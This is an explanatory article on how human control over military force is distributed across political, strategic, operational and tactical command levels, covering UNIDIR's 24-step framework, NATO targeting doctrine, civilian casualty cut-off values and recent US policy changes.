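# Human control over the use of military force at the strategic, operational and tactical levels

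## What are the levels of military command, and why look for human control at each of them?

Human control over the use of military force is people's ability to decide whether armed forces use force, against what, and within what limits. Armed forces spread those decisions over a hierarchy. Political leaders decide to intervene, commanders at several levels turn that decision into plans and orders, and a soldier, a pilot or a machine carries out the attack. Public debate has mostly dealt with this last step, especially with weapons that can select and strike a target by themselves. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), an annotated chart published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts at the top of the hierarchy and sets out, level by level, the decisions that lead up to an attack and the law that applies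 to each.

### The levels of command

Most major armed forces recognise three levels of command, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. Strategic command translates a political aim into military objectives. Operational command turns those broad objectives into concrete tasks for the forces in the field. Tactical command directs the units, aircraft, individual soldiers and weapons that carry out the tasks and may come into direct contact with the enemy. The political leadership sits above all three levels and decides that a military intervention is necessary. It may be a single government, a coalition, the UN Security Council or an alliance such as NATO.

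*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how an order passes down through NATO. The North Atlantic Council, made up of member states' representatives, decides that the alliance must intervene. It then hands down political guidance, overall military objectives and a list of approved "target sets", which are broad categories such as air defences or military supplies. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, has to make all of this specific.

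Suppose the approved target sets include air defences. The commander's staff would work out which radar sites and missile batteries matter most, and the commander would approve a list and assign one of the radar sites to the air component. The air component's planners would choose the hour and direction of the attack, and a pilot would fly it. By take-off, other people would have decided what to hit, with what kind of weapon and under what restrictions. People at each level still have real choices to make, because the guidance from above is often, in Ekelhof's words, "very broad and vague".

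### Targeting and the law that governs it

The military calls this work targeting. It involves selecting and prioritising targets, matching means to them, attacking, and assessing the result. It once meant little more than destroying enemy troops and equipment on the battlefield. In current NATO doctrine, it is a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment that is used in the next cycle. Under this doctrine, the means include electronic warfare and information operations as well as bombs.

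Targeting is either deliberate or dynamic, depending on how much time planners have. In deliberate targeting, they know about a target early enough to study it, approve it and schedule an attack or hold one ready. Dynamic targeting goes through largely the same steps faster, for targets that turn up unexpectedly or that planners knew about but had not developed in time. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) distinguishes the two by how specific the approval is. Deliberate targeting approves a particular target, say an enemy vehicle at a particular place, while dynamic targeting relies on an approved category, say enemy vehicles of a certain type, and someone must gather the missing details before an attack. Deliberate targeting allows closer analysis of the intelligence, but dynamic targeting can exploit an opening that lasts minutes. Both require approval from someone with target engagement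 authority, the power to approve an attack on that target.

Two bodies of law bear on these decisions. *Jus ad bellum* governs whether a state may resort to force at all, and its core is the UN Charter's ban on force between states, with exceptions such as self-defence. International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict or *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight. Four of its principles recur throughout targeting:

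- Military necessity confines force to what a legitimate military purpose requires.
- Distinction means that attackers must tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time.
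- Proportionality rules out an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, giving a warning or calling the attack off.

People at different levels apply different parts of this law. Political leaders and strategic commanders must respect *jus ad bellum*, while IHL binds the strategic, operational and tactical levels alike. To apply the law, they often depend on other people's work. Voss points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that decision-makers rely on intelligence to judge whether a target is a military objective, whether an attack is proportionate and which precautions would be effective.

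Armed forces also issue rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, how and on whose authority their troops may use force. According to UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza*, the Spanish edition of the framework, these rules guide every level of command throughout a mission, and they may be stricter than the law but never more permissive.

### Control over what?

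In the definition Roorda uses, an autonomous weapon system is one that chooses and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with nothing more for an operator to do. States began expert meetings on such weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Keeping humans in control soon became one of their main shared aims, but they could not agree on what humans should control. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list the states' proposals: the weapon, its "critical functions", the attack, the targeting process, and the final decision to use force. Most states did accept that control must mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment.

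Whether a weapon counts as under human control depends on what humans are supposed to control. Roorda gives the example of a machine that someone launches to find and destroy enemy tanks in a certain area, and that fires when its sensors match an object to a stored database. If humans must control the critical functions, usually understood as selecting and attacking targets, the machine fails to meet the requirement because software picks out the tank. If they must control "the attack", and that means sending the machine into the area for a limited period, the commander who orders the launch may well do so. If they must control the targeting process, one also has to consider the earlier decisions of the people who approved tanks as a category of target and judged that the area held few civilian vehicles that the machine could mistake for tanks.

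The disagreement has continued through more than a decade of meetings. When the experts finished their report in September 2026, Türkiye said it understood "control and human judgment" not to require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. In November, the treaty's members agreed to two more years of talks, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

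### From Roorda to the UNIDIR framework

Roorda's chapter in a NATO volume on autonomous systems proposed to shift attention away from the machine. IHL requires the effects of an attack to be lawful, but no rule requires the weapon itself to make that judgment. A weapon that discriminates poorly can therefore be lawful where there are only tanks to hit. Roorda thinks critics of autonomous weapons applied the wrong test when they asked whether software could ever tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh proportionality.

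On this view, the important moment is the point of no return, after which nobody can influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight, it comes some time after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For the tank-hunting machine, it is the launch, before the machine has found any tanks. Whoever lets the process go past that point must be satisfied that the expected effects will be lawful. Planners can make that judgment easier by shrinking the area, shortening the mission or narrowing the types of target. Because people do this planning and make this judgment, Roorda concludes that weapon systems "are never truly autonomous". The argument depends on states planning this carefully, and Roorda grants that even then lawful conduct is not guaranteed.

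Merel Ekelhof shares Roorda's interest in planning but drops the idea of a single central decision. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof interviewed or talked with more than fifty military practitioners, attended targeting courses and took part in wargames. Ekelhof found that target selection, supposedly a critical function of the weapon, happens in several phases of the targeting cycle, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof also suggests that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. That estimate is too rough to rely on, but if it is anywhere near right, a debate about operators and weapons leaves out most of the work. Ekelhof therefore proposed discussing "autonomous targeting" instead of autonomous weapons.

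In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof tests the usual idea of "meaningful human control" on an ordinary mission. An F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain, using satellite-guided bombs. The pilot flies to within range and releases them when the computer indicates, typically without seeing the target or doing any legal analysis along the way. The F-16 is not considered an autonomous weapon, yet it is doubtful whether the pilot exercises meaningful control. Ekelhof argues that control is distributed among many people, and sometimes machines, at different points in the cycle, and therefore asks whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. This account fits the F-16 case better than Roorda's, though Roorda's has the advantage of identifying one person whose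 decision carries responsibility.

In 2019 Ekelhof developed the argument in an article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, and in a doctoral dissertation, *The Distributed Conduct of War*. UNIDIR names the dissertation as one of the two works behind its framework.

### What the framework contains

The framework's main claim is that people take critical decisions about the use of force well before anyone deploys a weapon, autonomous or otherwise, and that decisions at one level shape those at the next. A decision is critical if it settles whether, against whom or how force will be used, or greatly narrows the options. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli drew the process as an iceberg. The tip is the tactical execution of a mission, which is the part outsiders see. The planning lies beneath it, and the political decision to intervene is at the very bottom, so the chart reads from bottom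 to top. Each step has notes on its military meaning to the left and on legal considerations to the right.

The table lists the 24 steps from first to last, with their names translated from the Spanish edition.

| Level | Steps |
|---|---|
| Political | 1. Decision that a military intervention is necessary<br>2. Political guidance and objectives, and mandate if there is one |
| Strategic | 3. Overall military objectives and desired end state<br>4. Non-combatant casualty cut-off value<br>5. Target sets, including restricted, no-strike and time-sensitive targets<br>6. Rules of engagement, including delegation, permissions and authorities |
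| Operational | 7. Operational objectives, guidance and intent<br>8. Target analysis<br>9. Target vetting and validation<br>10. Target nomination<br>11. Target prioritisation<br>12. Choice of weapon ("weaponeering") and collateral damage estimate<br>13. Target approval, with operational limits and parameters |
| Tactical: planning | 14. Target details<br>15. Use of weapons and their effects<br>16. Contingency planning<br>17. Assessment, preparation and modification of equipment<br>18. Mission briefing |
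| Tactical: execution | 19. Find<br>20. Fix, including positive identification<br>21. Track<br>22. Target<br>23. Engage, or suspend or cancel the attack<br>24. Assess and, if necessary, attack again |

Eighteen of the 24 steps come before the search for the target begins. This count is weak evidence by itself, because Ekelhof and Persi Paoli chose how finely to divide each level, and a single step near the end, such as cancelling an attack, can matter more than several early ones. They wanted to show where critical decisions are made and what law the decision-makers must consider, and to give diplomats something more definite to debate. They don't specify how much control would be enough at any step.

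They call the chart a simplified overview. In practice, according to Ekelhof, the phases of the cycle overlap and run in both directions. Roorda notes that when weapons are scarce, commanders often choose targets to suit the weapons they have, which reverses the official order. The type of mission, the terrain, the weather and the time available can also cut a step short.

The terms come partly from Western doctrine. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say the underlying concepts apply to military decision-making more broadly. But the two studies by Roorda and Ekelhof that led up to the framework both use NATO as their model, so they are weak evidence of how other armed forces make decisions.

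The list also has an unacknowledged gap. It starts with a political decision to intervene and leaves out the people who designed the weapon, perhaps years earlier. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* uses an imagined strike that kills six non-combatants to argue that an inquiry should also examine the weapon's developers and designers and the campaign planner who allowed it into the area.

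The framework covers targeting operations, and its most consequential exclusions are self-defence and what soldiers call combat engagement, in which forces meet directly and targets emerge during the operation. Roorda explains that units in combat engagement need no approval for individual attacks when they respond to the enemy. Ekelhof had left self-defence out of the 2018 article for a similar reason, since it allows less time to plan and involves no elaborate targeting process. This boundary is sensible for a study of targeting, but it excludes some of the most automated weapons in service. The American Phalanx ship-defence gun, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome can all search for, track and engage incoming threats on their own, and systems of this kind have existed for decades.

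## What do political leaders and strategic commanders decide?

In the first six steps of the UNIDIR framework, a state decides whether to use force, what it hopes to achieve, and how much its officers may do without asking permission. Political leaders make the first two decisions. Strategic commanders do most of the work on the other four, though ministers and presidents often keep final approval. Few of these decisions concern a particular building or person, but they determine which ones a targeting staff will later consider.

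### The decision to intervene

Under the UNIDIR framework, only political bodies, including regional organisations, may decide to intervene. The UN Charter limits these decisions. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, and requires a state exercising it to report to the Council immediately. The Council can also authorise force, and a regional organisation needs its authorisation before taking enforcement action. Outside these provisions, a government may invite foreign troops onto its own territory.

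States disagree most about self-defence. Article 51 refers to an attack that occurs, but most states also claim the right when an attack is imminent, according to the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009). Four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote the handbook for training, because states generally classify their real rules. They add that force in self-defence must be proportional, meaning that its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the defence requires. Proportionality in IHL is a different test, which applies to each attack. Whether a state has the right to go to war is a separate legal question from whether its forces obey IHL while fighting it.

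The decision whether to intervene gives political leaders powerful but crude control. They can rule out every later attack by refusing, which no other step can do, but if they approve, nearly everything remains open. Political leaders generally also decide, based on a legal analysis of the facts, whether their forces should treat the situation as a war between states, a conflict with an armed group, or no armed conflict at all. In an armed conflict, troops may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, whereas outside one, many states allow deadly force only against people who threaten life. Classifying a situation as an armed conflict can therefore greatly increase the number of people troops may kill, before anyone has drawn up a list of targets.

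Military units can use force to defend themselves without waiting for a political decision. Cole and colleagues distinguish national self-defence, which the highest authorities decide to invoke, from a unit's right to defend itself. A warship's captain can return fire without first asking the government for permission, although some states let senior commanders restrict that right.

### Political guidance and the mandate

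Political leaders next set out their aims and the limits on pursuing them. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council gives this guidance to the Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body. Ekelhof describes it as a mixture of diplomatic, economic and military considerations, and any restrictions the Council wants to impose. If an international body has issued a mandate, the guidance must stay within it.

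In March 2011, the Security Council authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack in Libya, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. The Council set a purpose and excluded one means of achieving it. It did not settle whether the intervening states could help rebels overthrow the government, and Russia and the NATO powers later argued over this.

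According to Ekelhof, a joint force commander derives the campaign's objectives from the mandate, so commanders have to settle whatever political leaders left undecided. The mandate provides only a legal basis for using force, and international humanitarian law still governs every attack.

### Military objectives and the desired end state

Strategic commanders set military objectives, choose the means, and describe the end state, the situation that would count as success. Under the framework, the strategy must serve a legitimate military purpose, use lawful means, and avoid excessive civilian losses.

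The objective affects how long a campaign lasts and how it is fought. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 says the American mission in Yemen is to "degrade" the capabilities of the Houthis, the armed movement that attacked shipping in the Red Sea. In Iraq and Syria, the aim is the "enduring defeat" of Islamic State, with local partner forces doing the ground fighting. A commander can degrade a force by bombing its launchers and stores, and can stop at almost any point. Defeating a force for good requires ground troops to take and hold towns, and they may need air support for years.

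Objectives also affect the legal assessment of single attacks. Destroying a bridge brings much more military advantage if the plan depends on keeping enemy tanks on the far bank. The advantage must still be concrete and direct, so a commander cannot count winning the war as the benefit of each bomb. Staff can also lose sight of the objectives when they become absorbed in the daily routine. Ekelhof quotes an American air force doctrine that warns this can lead to "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

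### The non-combatant casualty cut-off value

Before an attack, planners estimate how many civilians it is likely to harm. The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the highest estimate that a commander may accept without asking a superior. UNIDIR treats setting this value as a strategic decision that reflects the judgement of political authorities. In American practice, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, a commander whose estimate exceeded the value had to seek approval from a superior, who might be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president.

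The cut-off determines who has to approve an attack, but nobody may approve one that breaks the rule of proportionality, which sets the legal limit on civilian harm. Chatham House (2018), a London research institute, explains that people making a proportionality assessment weigh the expected harm against the expected military advantage. The cut-off doesn't take military advantage into account. It also counts only harm to people, whereas the legal assessment includes damage to civilian objects and the natural environment.

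Suppose the cut-off is 10. One proposed attack would destroy a supply truck that the enemy could replace within a day, and would probably kill four civilians. The local commander has the authority to approve it, but four deaths are probably excessive for so small a gain, which would make the attack unlawful. Another attack would destroy a missile battery that is about to fire on several hundred troops, and would probably kill twelve civilians. The local commander must refer it to a superior, who may lawfully approve it if the advantage is great enough and nobody can find a feasible way to reduce the harm. The table adds the two remaining combinations.

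| Expected civilian deaths | Target | Who may approve | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Replaceable supply truck | Local commander | Probably not |
| 4 | Missile battery about to fire | Local commander | Probably |
| 12 | Replaceable supply truck | Higher authority | No |
| 12 | Missile battery about to fire | Higher authority | Possibly |

The superior applies the same legal test as the local commander, so referral cannot make a disproportionate attack lawful. The duty to take precautions still applies when the estimate is below the cut-off. If planners expect an attack to kill two civilians now but none at midnight, and the target will still be there, they should wait.

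A cut-off that applies to single attacks also doesn't limit the total number of expected civilian deaths. With a cut-off of 10, commanders could order fifty attacks, each with an estimate of nine civilian deaths, for an expected total of 450, without referring any of them.

In practice the number may influence the legal judgement, although it is not supposed to. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that commanders can start from a fixed figure and adjust too little for the case in front of them. They may then treat anything below the figure as acceptable. This risk is plausible, though Dorsey does not measure it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defense Daily that cut-offs force a conversation about civilian casualties that might not otherwise happen. Both effects can occur together, because a cut-off draws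 attention to attacks above it and away from attacks below it.

### How cut-off values have changed

American limits of this kind go back to the first night of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001, when the crew of a CIA Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. According to Peter Gersten, the retired air force officer who headed the Predator operations cell, a lawyer at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, stopped the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians, and Omar drove away. Gersten told Defense Daily that a CENTCOM conference some months later agreed on numbers in advance, mainly so that commanders could answer such objections. If this account is right, the limits were originally meant to allow strikes at least as much as to restrict them.

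The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The present name was in use by 2011. During much of the Obama administration, the value was zero for most targets, but 30 for a target as important as Osama bin Laden. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the value stayed at zero until commanders received looser rules at the end of 2016.

Even a zero value did not prevent attacks in which officers expected civilian deaths, because they could request a higher one. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in that campaign, recalled telephoning General Lloyd Austin at night to request a value of 15 and receiving approval "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and it leaves out any requests that officers didn't make because they expected a refusal. But if a superior always agrees, requiring his approval adds little control beyond delaying the decision and putting a second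 officer on record as approving it.

The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said they had been neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, also doubted them, because the military did not check its estimates against actual deaths. For Iraq in 2003, his team had relied on old census figures. Cut-offs can also limit only the harm that somebody foresees. In March 2017, an American general approved a strike on two snipers in west Mosul without knowing that there were civilians in the building. The bomb set off explosives inside and killed more than 100 civilians.

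Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said that civilian harm falls when the value is low and the message from the top is clear. David Deptula, a retired air force general, objected that a value of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs the war, giving a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both effects are plausible, but neither man gave Defense Daily figures showing which is larger.

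Israel changed its limits much more abruptly. Patrick Kingsley and colleagues reported in the New York Times in December 2024 that the military's leadership issued an order on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas-led attack. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier fighting in Gaza, they reported, officers could often strike only if they expected no civilian harm. The limit was sometimes five civilians and rarely ten or more. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces obeyed the law. Dorsey quotes an operator who also gave the Israeli magazine +972 a figure of 20, "even without special permission", and said it applied to strikes on anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform.

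The Israeli limit of 20 is lower than the American limit of 30 in 2003, so the number alone is a poor measure of restraint. Restraint also depends on which targets the limit covers, who can use it and how often. A value of 30 for bin Laden applied to one man, while the Israeli limit covered thousands of ordinary fighters.

The campaign against Islamic State shows roughly how many attacks one such rule can govern. CENTCOM counted 29,826 coalition strikes between August 2014 and June 2018, or about 635 a month. At that rate, a rule in force for six months would apply to some 3,800 strikes. If a commander raised the cut-off from zero to 10, an officer could approve an attack with an estimate of three civilian deaths, which the officer would previously have had to refer upward. Pilots would still fly the same aircraft and release the same bombs, so the change would not be visible to someone who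 looked only at the weapon and its operator.

It is harder to establish how many deaths such a change causes. The coalition acknowledged at least 1,059 civilian deaths over the same period. The looser rules may not be the only cause of a rise after 2016, because the heaviest fighting moved into the crowded streets of Mosul at about the same time.

### Target sets, no-strike lists and restricted lists

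Political leaders can approve target sets as broad as transport, lines of communication or electric power, which are UNIDIR's examples. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council may also name time-sensitive targets, which have priority over others. Ekelhof infers that target selection runs from the top down and begins before the targeting cycle formally starts.

When political leaders approve a category of targets, such as electric power, someone further down the chain of command must still check that each site is a lawful target. A substation that feeds an air-defence network may well be a military objective, but one that supplies only homes and a hospital is not. The more categories leaders approve, the more checking is needed.

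Leaders and commanders also limit what forces may attack. A no-strike list names places that forces must not attack, usually because the law protects them, as it does hospitals and places of worship. A restricted list names valid military targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. A commander might restrict a radio mast because intelligence staff are listening to its traffic, or a fuel depot because the country would struggle to function without it after the war. These lists can save lives without new technology, but a no-strike list protects a place only if someone has entered it on the list and recorded its location correctly.

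### Rules of engagement and delegated authority

National authorities approve rules of engagement for their own forces. An international organisation's governing body can also authorise them, with its members' agreement. Operational staff usually draft the rules with legal advisers. Cole and colleagues' handbook provides a menu of numbered rules with blanks to fill in. Rule 20A, for instance, permits non-deadly force to accomplish the mission, and rule 20C permits force "up to and including deadly force". If the authorities issue no rule from series 20, troops may defend themselves but may not carry out planned attacks. More generally, the handbook requires commanders to treat anything the rules leave out as forbidden, except individual and unit self-defence.

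The rules also distribute authority. A government can issue a rule but reserve its use to a named commander. The rule then has no effect until that commander activates it for a single case, a period, an area or a mission. Subordinates may tighten the rules they receive but cannot loosen them, and must ask for a change if they find the rules unsuitable. A political leader can therefore keep close control of a sensitive type of attack, or give up that control by moving target engagement authority from a general to a more junior officer.

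Governments often set much stricter limits than IHL requires. They may forbid any attack with foreseeable collateral damage or any attack likely to kill children, or they may order troops to disable an object instead of destroying it. The handbook's model checklist for an attack keeps such policy separate from law. An attack must pass both a policy test, whether the rules and the targeting directive permit any collateral damage, and a legal test, whether the expected harm would be excessive.

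The law is difficult to put into short orders, and *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* (2015) examines one troublesome term, "declared hostile force". In American practice, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members even if they have done nothing threatening. The article argues that the term must cover only the fighters of a party to the conflict, and not civilian employees or, in some cases, political leaders. The person who makes the declaration therefore decides in advance whom a pilot may treat as an enemy, even if the declaration is loosely worded.

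### United States policy in 2026

American rules of engagement for current operations are secret, so outsiders depend on official statements and on people willing to talk to journalists. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security personnel said that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. By contrast, the Department of War (the Pentagon) told Congress that American forces routinely follow standards more protective of civilians than the law requires, and that all operations in 2025 followed the practices in a 2016 executive order on civilian casualties.

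These accounts are partly compatible. A government can let lower-ranking officers approve attacks on more kinds of target and still follow the law, or even apply stricter rules than the law requires. But the officials' account, if true, would mean looser control from the top.

In 2022 the Pentagon launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which placed staff in the regional commands to study civilian life in combat zones and advise on strikes. Early in 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the top commanders whether to shrink the programme or abolish it. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that nine chose the option that preserved the most of it, a 65 percent cut in staff, and two rejected every cut on offer. CENTCOM wanted to keep all 16 of its staff and warned of "an increased risk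 of target misidentification", but Hegseth gutted the programme.

The Department of War has lost much of its civilian-protection staff, though its written policy remains. It still describes a 2023 instruction that requires the commands to maintain cells for assessing civilian harm. But Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department had cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. By August 2026 it was considering a partial restoration. In September it sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group that the United States had co-founded met at NATO headquarters, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

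The Department of War acknowledged 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen. It was still assessing 15 other incidents there. It classed all three strikes as attacks on a declared hostile force. The total excludes everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, as CBS News noted in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The department found no civilian casualties in that region and referred readers to its legal definitions of civilians and combatants. Its figures therefore depend partly on an earlier decision about who counts as a civilian. The department did not publish how many deaths planners had expected from the three strikes in Yemen or the rank of the officers who approved them.

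## What does the operational level decide?

Operational commanders and their staffs turn a broad category, such as military supplies, into a list of particular places, objects and people to attack. In NATO, the joint force commander directs this work and gives orders to the air, land, sea and special operations components.

In an invented case, the North Atlantic Council has approved military supplies and storage as a target set. A fuel depot on the edge of a town serves an enemy armoured brigade, but also the town's buses and ambulances. A block of flats stands 120 metres from the nearest storage tank. The Council's members have never heard of this depot, so someone at a lower level must decide whether to bomb it. The Council could have stopped the process by not approving the target set, and its own legal question was whether the set contained things that forces may lawfully attack.

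### The targeting cycle

The alliance sets out the procedure in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which replaced an edition from 2016. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec still listed it as the current edition in 2026. The cycle has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targets.
2. Staff develop possible targets, and the commander or a delegate validates them.
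3. Specialists work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect, and what else they might harm.
4. The commander approves and ranks targets and assigns them to the components.
5. The components plan and carry out the missions.
6. Staff assess the results and recommend whether to attack again.

The joint force headquarters leads the first four phases. The first produces a targeting annex to the operation plan, which names who may validate targets and approve attacks.

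### From a target set to a list of targets

Ekelhof divides target development into five functions: analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation.

**Analysis** starts with the enemy's systems. For the depot, analysts would ask how the brigade gets its fuel, which parts of its supply chain it could not replace, and what would happen if one of them failed. This work can take months and require outside experts. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong point could start a large fire, endanger the population and damage the plant beyond repair. Analysts record each candidate target's identity, location, function, significance and description. They then consider how the enemy would compensate for losing it.

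The legal question at this point is whether the depot is a military objective. The lead analyst can stop the process by reporting that the brigade now gets its fuel by rail from elsewhere.

Ideally, analysts would do this work in peacetime, but governments are wary of studying targets in countries they are not in conflict with. According to Ekelhof, NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya and in the campaign against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Forces must then react to targets as they appear, with much less time for checks. NATO has since created a Centralised Targeting Capacity at RAF Molesworth in England, which prepares target files in peacetime as well as in war.

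**Vetting** checks whether the intelligence is correct and whether the target still serves the function recorded in its file. The 2021 doctrine leaves vetting to member states but includes a similar step called quality control, which intelligence staff coordinate at least one level of command above the joint force. If an officer there notices that the latest photograph of military tankers at the depot is six weeks old, the file can go back for more work. The law requires the attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the depot is a military objective.

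**Validation** takes place at a board chaired by the joint force commander or a delegate, with operations, intelligence and legal staff present. According to Ekelhof, their questions include whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if it were left alone.

As Roorda points out, when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the law also requires attackers to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. If a valve on the pipeline outside town would cut off the brigade just as well, the legal adviser should say so, and the chair should reject the depot.

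The allies do not fully agree on the law they are applying. Under the doctrine, if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object contributes to military action, staff must presume that it does not. The United States entered a reservation because it does not accept that the law contains this presumption. An American officer and a European colleague could therefore read the same inconclusive file on a depot that also fuels ambulances and reach opposite conclusions.

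The next step is **nomination**, in which the components propose validated targets for attack. The air commander can hold the depot back by nominating a more useful target instead. Staff then rank the nominated targets, which is called **prioritisation**, and check them again against the law, the rules of engagement and the limits that individual countries have set. Part of the legal check is whether the depot is still a military objective, because the facts may have changed since validation.

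Several lists keep track of how far each target has got.

| List | What is on it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Possible targets still in development | Staff finish the file and submit it for validation |
| Joint target list | Valid targets that the commander has not yet approved for attack | Components may nominate them |
| Restricted target list | Valid targets with limits on when or how forces may attack them | Only the authority that set a limit can lift it |
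| Joint prioritised target list | Targets that the commander has approved and ranked | Components have a formal order to engage them |
| No-strike list | Places and objects that law or policy protects | Forces must leave them alone unless a higher authority removes them from the list |

A target can be on both the restricted and prioritised lists. For example, the commander might order an attack on the depot's pumps but forbid any attack on its storage tanks.

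### Choosing the weapon

Once the depot is on the joint target list, specialists work out how to attack it, a process called weaponeering. They begin with the effect the commander wants, since interrupting the fuel supply for two weeks takes far less force than destroying the site. They then look for a critical element, a part the target cannot function without. At the depot this may be the pump house. Finally, they measure its coordinates precisely and recommend the type and number of weapons and how to deliver them.

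The number of bombs depends on how likely each one is to succeed. Suppose one small bomb has a 70 percent chance of wrecking the pump house. If the bombs succeed or fail independently, two have a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3²) and three have about 97 percent (1 − 0.3³). The third bomb adds only about six percentage points, and it could go astray near the flats. A single large bomb might be as likely to wreck the pump house as three small ones, but its blast and fragments would reach further.

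The legal question is which means and methods would avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. A cyber operation against the pumps' control system, instead of a bomb, might stop the fuel without an explosion, although NATO warns that such effects can spread through connected systems. The weaponeers cannot veto an attack, but in practice they can prevent this one by reporting that no available weapon would achieve the aim within the limits.

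### Estimating the harm

NATO has no collateral damage method of its own and uses the American one. Documents that the United States has released describe five levels of assessment. An analyst works through them in order and stops when the estimated risk to civilians is low:

1. Confirm the target's identity, and look for civilians and protected objects within range of the weapons' effects.
2. Check whether a guided weapon would keep its effects away from them, given the size of the target.
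3. Compare specific weapons and ways of delivering them.
4. Refine the plan by changing the fuse, the aim point or the direction of attack, and take account of how nearby buildings are constructed.
5. If occupied buildings are still within range, estimate the casualties inside them at different times of day.

Suppose the flats remain within range at the fourth level. About 60 people are at home at night and 20 at noon. If the model predicts that one in ten of them would be casualties, the estimate is six at night and two at noon. With a cut-off value of five, the commander would have to refer a night attack to a superior but could approve one at noon.

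These figures are less exact than they look. The American method does not model secondary explosions, although burning fuel may be the greatest danger at a fuel depot, as stored explosives were in west Mosul. The method also leaves out passing people and vehicles, weapon malfunctions and crew mistakes. A noon attack looks safer partly because the estimate omits the bus drivers queuing for fuel. Mission planners have to account for these risks later, and Roorda lists secondary explosions and civilians' daily routines among the things they may assess.

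The estimate covers only immediate physical damage, so it also omits patients whom ambulances cannot reach the following week. NATO says that staff may need specialised models from member states or an expert centre for industrial sites and for chemical, biological or nuclear facilities. Even for ordinary bombs, the countries that own the weapons often keep the necessary technical data, so some allied officers who rely on an estimate may be unable to check it.

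The estimate is still useful because it makes staff look for the flats and compare weapons and times of attack before anyone takes off. But, like the cut-off value, it cannot show whether the attack is proportionate. NATO describes it as a tool to "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander".

### The targeting board and the commander's options

A working group reviews each file several times before it reaches the Joint Targeting Coordination Board. According to Ekelhof, the board typically brings together the commander, representatives of the components and of the participating countries, and specialist advisers, including a lawyer. The chief targeteer, the legal adviser and the director of operations may each brief the commander, who then decides. Ekelhof names three possible decisions, to approve, disapprove or suspend a target. NATO's rules on restricted targets and referral add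 two more. For the depot, the commander could:

- approve the attack and put the depot on the prioritised list, with a proposed weapon and a component to carry out the attack;
- limit the attack, for instance to the pump house, with small bombs, at an hour when nobody is queuing;
- suspend the decision until a drone has watched the site for a week;
- refuse, which takes the depot out of the current plan;
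- refer the decision upward, if the attack exceeds the commander's authority.

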